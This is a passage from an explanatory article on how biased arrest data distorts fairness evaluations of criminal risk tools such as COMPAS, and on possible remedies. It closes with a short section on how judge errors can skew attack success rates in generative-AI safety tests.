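Studies of individuals give somewhat different results. Two that asked people about their own crimes, a 1970s survey of inmates and a long-running study of serious juvenile offenders, found no racial disparity in the chance of arrest. Their samples are older or narrower than NIBRS, but they are closer to the population a risk tool scores than a list of all recorded assaults is.

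### Which group has more hidden recidivists?

In their 2020 example, Fogliato and colleagues placed all the hidden recidivists among white defendants. For violent crime, the raw arrest rates instead suggest that a larger share of Black reoffenders are hidden. Suppose every violent reoffender commits three offenses, each with an independent 21 percent chance of arrest for white offenders and 17 percent for Black offenders. Then 49 percent of white reoffenders and 57 percent of Black reoffenders would escape arrest entirely. If 10 percent of each group had a new violent arrest, the true reoffending rates would be about 20 percent for white people and 23 percent for Black people.

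The direction affects some fairness findings more than others. Suppose that 5 percent of the Black defendants in ProPublica's data, about 185 people, were hidden recidivists and no white defendants were. By the same algebra as before, the Black false positive rate would be between 39 and 50 percent, still well above the white rate of 23 percent. The Black false negative rate would be between 26 and 34 percent, still below the white rate of 48 percent. But positive predictive value would be between 63 and 71 percent for Black defendants, compared with 59 percent for white defendants. A high-risk rating would therefore mean a greater chance of reoffending for a Black defendant than for a white one, whereas in the 2020 example the reverse could be true.

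For drug crime, comparisons of surveyed drug use with arrests support the 2020 example. COMPAS predicts any new misdemeanor or felony, and most arrests are for lower-level offenses, so for that score it is reasonable to assume that the hidden recidivists are white defendants. That assumption would be a poor one for a tool that predicts only violent arrests. An evaluator of such a tool would do better to try a range of α for each group, including values that are higher for Black defendants.

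### Is COMPAS biased as a measure of reoffending?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that COMPAS is biased against Black people as a measure of reoffending, though not as a measure of re-arrest. They maintain that racial bias in arrest data extends well beyond drug crime, and that there is no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate.

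They have strong figures for drug crimes, where Black people made up 29 percent of arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. For other crimes, they cite a study by Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger for the claim that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offense. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* reports that Lantz and Wenger found in that study that violent incidents with Black offenders led to arrest less often overall, and that when Black and white people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested.

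Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite a meta-analysis in which police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the NIBRS results, because officers decide whether to arrest a suspect only after the suspect has been found. Suppose police find 40 percent of Black offenders and arrest 90 percent of those they find, while they find 60 percent of white offenders and arrest 80 percent of those. Overall, they would arrest 36 percent of Black offenders and 48 percent of white ones, even though they were more likely to arrest the Black suspects they found.

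Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, but the National Crime Victimization Survey collects victims' accounts of offenders whether or not an arrest followed. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) describes racial disparities in both offending and arrest rates, and notes that explanations often focus on structural socioeconomic inequality.

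A narrower version of their argument still holds. They point out that judges and parole boards mainly want to know whether someone will commit a violent crime, while COMPAS predicts an arrest for any offense. If police arrest Black people disproportionately for drug possession, those arrests can make a Black defendant look more dangerous than a white defendant with the same chance of committing a violent crime. This could happen even if police arrested violent offenders of both races at the same rate.

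## What to do when the label is biased

Arrests miss many reoffenders, and may miss more of them in one group than in another. An evaluator who knows this can try to correct the label, adjust the tool until it looks fair on the label they have, change what the tool predicts or what goes into it, or report how much the bias could change the results. These options differ mainly in how much they assume about crimes that never led to an arrest.

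### Correcting the label

The usual corrections assume constant noise, meaning that the police miss reoffenders at random within each racial group. One miss rate per group is then enough to convert re-arrest rates into reoffending rates. Developers can also use these miss rates in training, by penalizing mistakes on re-arrested people more heavily to make up for the reoffenders the police missed.

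That number is hard to find. Fogliato and colleagues tried two methods on the COMPAS data with the same prediction model, and got 13 percent for white defendants with one and 55 percent with the other.

The lower figure depends on the riskiest people in the data being certain to reoffend. If their chance of reoffending is 95 percent, the police miss only about 8 percent of reoffenders.

The higher figure assumes that everyone who reoffended was certain to do so. A good model should then give every re-arrested person the same probability of re-arrest, equal to the share of reoffenders the police catch. The probabilities were about 45 percent, and the method attributes the whole shortfall from 100 percent to missed arrests. But the models were right only about 66 percent of the time, and a weak model gives middling probabilities to almost everyone, so the method counts the model's uncertainty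 as missed arrests.

The 55 percent figure can't be right if the noise is constant. In ProPublica's counts, the police re-arrested 59 percent of the white defendants with a higher-risk rating. If they caught only 45 percent of reoffenders at every level of risk, 131 percent of those defendants would have reoffended. The 13 percent figure implies that 68 percent reoffended, which is possible, but that figure had a standard deviation of 11 points across 20 random splits of the data. Moving it one standard deviation in either direction changes the implied reoffending rate to 60 or 78 percent.

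The researchers also corrected the COMPAS data with estimated miss rates, repeated the calibration test, and again found no significant difference by race. This result offers little reassurance because the correction assumes that misses are random within each group. Without that assumption, 20 hidden recidivists at a single score are enough to reverse the finding. The evidence on violent crime also counts against a constant miss rate, since police in Nashville made arrests in about twice the share of simple assaults that police in Memphis did.

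*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) tries to recover the true outcome using other variables that the source of bias doesn't affect. For reoffending, those variables can't include prior arrests or most of what is in a police file.

### Why police records can't supply the correction

NIBRS, the FBI's incident database, records which known crimes led to an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* gives two reasons why this isn't enough to supply the missing number.

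NIBRS contains little information about why a crime did not lead to an arrest. An evaluator might want to remove the effect of a discriminatory policing strategy but keep the effect of a case being hard to solve. The law may require that distinction, but evaluators can't make it from these records, which also leave out unreported crimes.

The other obstacle is that a risk tool scores people, but NIBRS counts crimes and doesn't identify offenders, so nobody can tell whether ten people or one committed ten unsolved robberies. Criminologists have found that most offenders commit a few crimes a year, while a small group commit more than 100 and have a low chance of arrest for each. Suppose one person commits two crimes with a 20 percent chance of arrest each time, and another commits 100 with a 2 percent chance. The first has a 36 percent chance of at least one arrest and the second an 87 percent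 chance. An evaluator who applied the arrest rate per crime to people would wrongly conclude that the second person was more likely to escape arrest.

Surveys in which people report their own offending could capture some of what arrest records miss, but most cover young people in particular places, and their results may not hold for older defendants elsewhere.

### Making the tool fair on recorded arrests

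A developer can instead leave the label alone and constrain the tool so that its error rates on recorded arrests match across groups. Fogliato and colleagues tested whether error rates that match on arrests could also match on reoffending. They compared four ways of rating the COMPAS defendants, each with cutoffs that rated about 30 percent of people high-risk. As in their main analysis, they assumed that everyone who reoffended without being rearrested was white.

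| Method | Constrained to be fair on re-arrest? | Could error rates be equal on reoffending? |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score above 6 | No | Not at any α up to 0.20 |
| Logistic regression | No | Not at any α up to 0.20 |
| Logistic regression, ratings adjusted afterward | Yes | Yes, once α passes 0.08 |
| Support vector machine (another standard classifier), constrained in training | Yes | Yes, once α passes 0.08 |

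The constrained methods, which were designed to equalize false negative rates, did better than the others, but the test shows only that parity was possible. At α = 0.12, where both groups reoffend equally often, the constrained support vector machine came close to parity if a third of the hidden recidivists had high-risk ratings. With a different share, the false negative rates would differ again.

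The false negative rate is a good choice to constrain because it doesn't change when reoffenders within a group escape arrest at random. If they don't escape at random, the constraint can do harm. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* warns that developers who fix a bias using only re-arrest data may make the bias on reoffending worse.

In a hypothetical example, 40 people reoffend in Eastside and the police arrest them all. The tool had rated 16 of them low risk, so its false negative rate there is 40 percent. In Westside, 50 people reoffend and the police arrest 40. The tool had rated 10 of those 40 low risk, along with all 10 whom the police missed. The true rate in Westside is also 40 percent, but the recorded rate, which counts only people who were arrested, is 25 percent. To equalize the recorded rates, a developer lowers scores in Westside until 16 of the 40 arrested people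 are rated low risk. The recorded rates now match, but the true rate is 52 percent in Westside and still 40 percent in Eastside.

A developer who equalizes error rates on arrests relies on much the same assumption as one who corrects the label, but may not realize it. The Pennsylvania sentencing data raise a similar problem with calibration. Recalibrating the score to match arrests would lower white offenders' scores relative to Black offenders', widening the gap. But if about 3 percent of white offenders reoffended without being arrested, that could explain the whole miscalibration. Fogliato and colleagues suggest considering this before making a correction that increases disparities.

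### Changing the target

In health care, evaluators have been able to replace a bad label with a better one. Hospitals used an algorithm that predicted patients' future costs to decide who should get extra care. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, recount that it looked well calibrated by race when evaluators checked it against costs, but researchers found large disparities when they checked it against more direct measures of health, because Black patients typically had lower costs than equally sick white patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* also reports, using a different statistical measure, that a difference between Black and white high-risk patients disappeared when the target changed from costs to active chronic conditions.

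A doctor can examine a patient to find out how sick they are, but no similar examination shows whether a defendant has reoffended, so developers of risk tools can only choose among recorded outcomes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* considers two ways to narrow the outcome that a tool predicts.

One option is to build a separate tool for each jurisdiction, so that differences in policing between cities don't distort comparisons between people. The authors think this is impossible in most cases, partly because the data don't exist. Separate tools also wouldn't remove any bias within each city.

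The other option is to predict one type of crime at a time. A tool that predicts any violent arrest will underestimate the risk of people whose likely crimes seldom lead to arrest. Suppose 20 percent of the people in each of two groups commit one new offense that the police learn about, rape in the first group and aggravated assault in the second. At the NIBRS arrest rates for white offenders, about 5 percent of the first group and 12 percent of the second would have a new arrest. A judge relying on a tool trained on those arrests might treat the sex offenders more leniently, although they were just as likely to reoffend.

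Tools that predict a single type of crime already exist for violence between intimate partners. They avoid comparing crimes with very different arrest rates. But when arrests for that crime are rare, developers have fewer cases to learn from, and the score still understates how often people reoffend.

### Leaving inputs out

Bias in arrests affects the inputs too, since nearly every risk tool uses a person's criminal history. The number of prior arrests understates the number of prior offenses, especially for frequent offenders. A record is also a skewed sample of the crimes a person has committed, because some types of crime lead to arrest far more often than others.

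*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an input to a model can make its predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is biased. Developers often include every input they have because they assume useless ones do no harm. Suppose two people have the same arrest record and the same 50 percent chance of reoffending, but police catch 60 percent of reoffenders in one person's neighborhood and 30 percent in the other's. Their chances of re-arrest are then 30 and 15 percent, so a tool that uses neighborhood to predict re-arrest will rate the first person twice as risky. Including neighborhood makes the tool better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting reoffending.

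The real difference may even be in the opposite direction. Where policing is heavy, fewer offenses lead to the same number of arrests, so the person from the heavily policed neighborhood has probably offended less often than the other.

The paper gives a rule for when to leave out an input. Suppose that, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, the extra input is related to the recorded label in one direction and is either related to the true outcome in the opposite direction or unrelated to it. Leaving that input out then reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome. The proof requires predictions that rise or fall in a straight line with the input. If the label differs from the truth only by noise unrelated to the inputs, the conventional advice that more information helps still holds.

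Applying the rule requires knowing how the input relates to actual offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county and simulated who reoffended under a range of assumptions. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed district. The model that used the district did worse if people from heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to. In the health-care data, where the researchers had a measure of actual need, a model trained to predict costs found more high-need patients when past costs and demographic details were removed from its inputs.

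Leaving out a person's city could improve predictions of reoffending, but the tool would then probably fail a test of calibration between cities on re-arrest. An evaluator who looked only at arrests would therefore prefer a tool that included city, even if it predicted reoffending less well.

Inputs that reveal a person's group can also make label bias more harmful. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that added label bias to several data sets. Unfairness grew faster where the other inputs predicted group membership well, and removing the inputs most closely related to group membership could reduce it. On COMPAS, where the other inputs are only weakly related to group membership, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. Removing inputs would therefore probably help less with COMPAS than with a tool that uses someone's address.

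### Reporting a range

All of these repairs depend on facts about unrecorded crime that an evaluator seldom has. An evaluator needs less knowledge to report how the conclusions would change under different assumptions. To do this, Liu and colleagues recommend checking whether a finding holds for several proxies and running a sensitivity analysis, for which they cite the 2020 paper. They add that practitioners need better tools for this.

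Agreement between proxies is reassuring only if the proxies have different faults. A new arrest, a conviction and a return to prison for a new crime usually begin with the police catching someone, so they can all miss the same offenders. Arrests for drug crime and arrests for violent crime make a better pair, because the evidence suggests that their racial biases run in different directions. A finding that held for both would be harder to dismiss as a product of policing.

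A sensitivity analysis is harder for readers to use than a single figure, because whether a court or legislature should consider a tool fair then depends on how many reoffenders the police missed. A single figure also depends on that number, but it rests on the unstated assumption that the police missed none.

Some organizations outside criminal justice already do part of this. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that the people who document a data set explain who chose its labels and how, and flag any labels at high risk of bias, including proxies. It does not ask them to report a range of results. *proxymate* (2026) describes software that Meta uses to test candidate proxies against the outcome the company cares about. In two applications Meta rejected every candidate, and in one it dropped a model trained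 on biased outcomes. Evaluators of risk tools can't test arrests this way because they have no measure of actual offending to compare them with.

### Imperfect judges in AI safety tests

Chouldechova has since worked on a similar problem in tests of generative AI. Testers try to get a system to produce harmful responses and report the share of attempts that succeed. A judge, often another AI model, decides which attempts succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when these success rates can show that one system is safer than another. The judge's verdict is the observed label, and the true outcome is whether the response was harmful under a clear definition.

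If t is the true share of harmful responses, the expected score is

(share of harmful responses the judge flags) × t + (share of harmless responses the judge flags) × (1 − t).

Two equally safe systems can therefore get different scores if the judge makes different mistakes on each. In the paper's example, half of each system's responses are harmful and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, yet the expected scores are 46 and 60 percent. Those figures imply that for the first system, the judge flags 76 percent of the harmful responses and 16 percent of the harmless ones, while for the second it flags 90 percent of the harmful responses and 30 percent of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, much as an overall arrest rate doesn't show which offenders the police miss.

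The paper cites cases where this seems to have happened. One earlier study reported that its judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of one model for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't make the connection to the work on arrests and cite none of those papers, though they do cite a textbook on measurement error that the 2020 paper also cites. They advise measuring and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system, and correcting the scores statistically where the errors differ substantially. This is more practical here than with arrests because experts can reread a sample of the responses and count the judge's mistakes.
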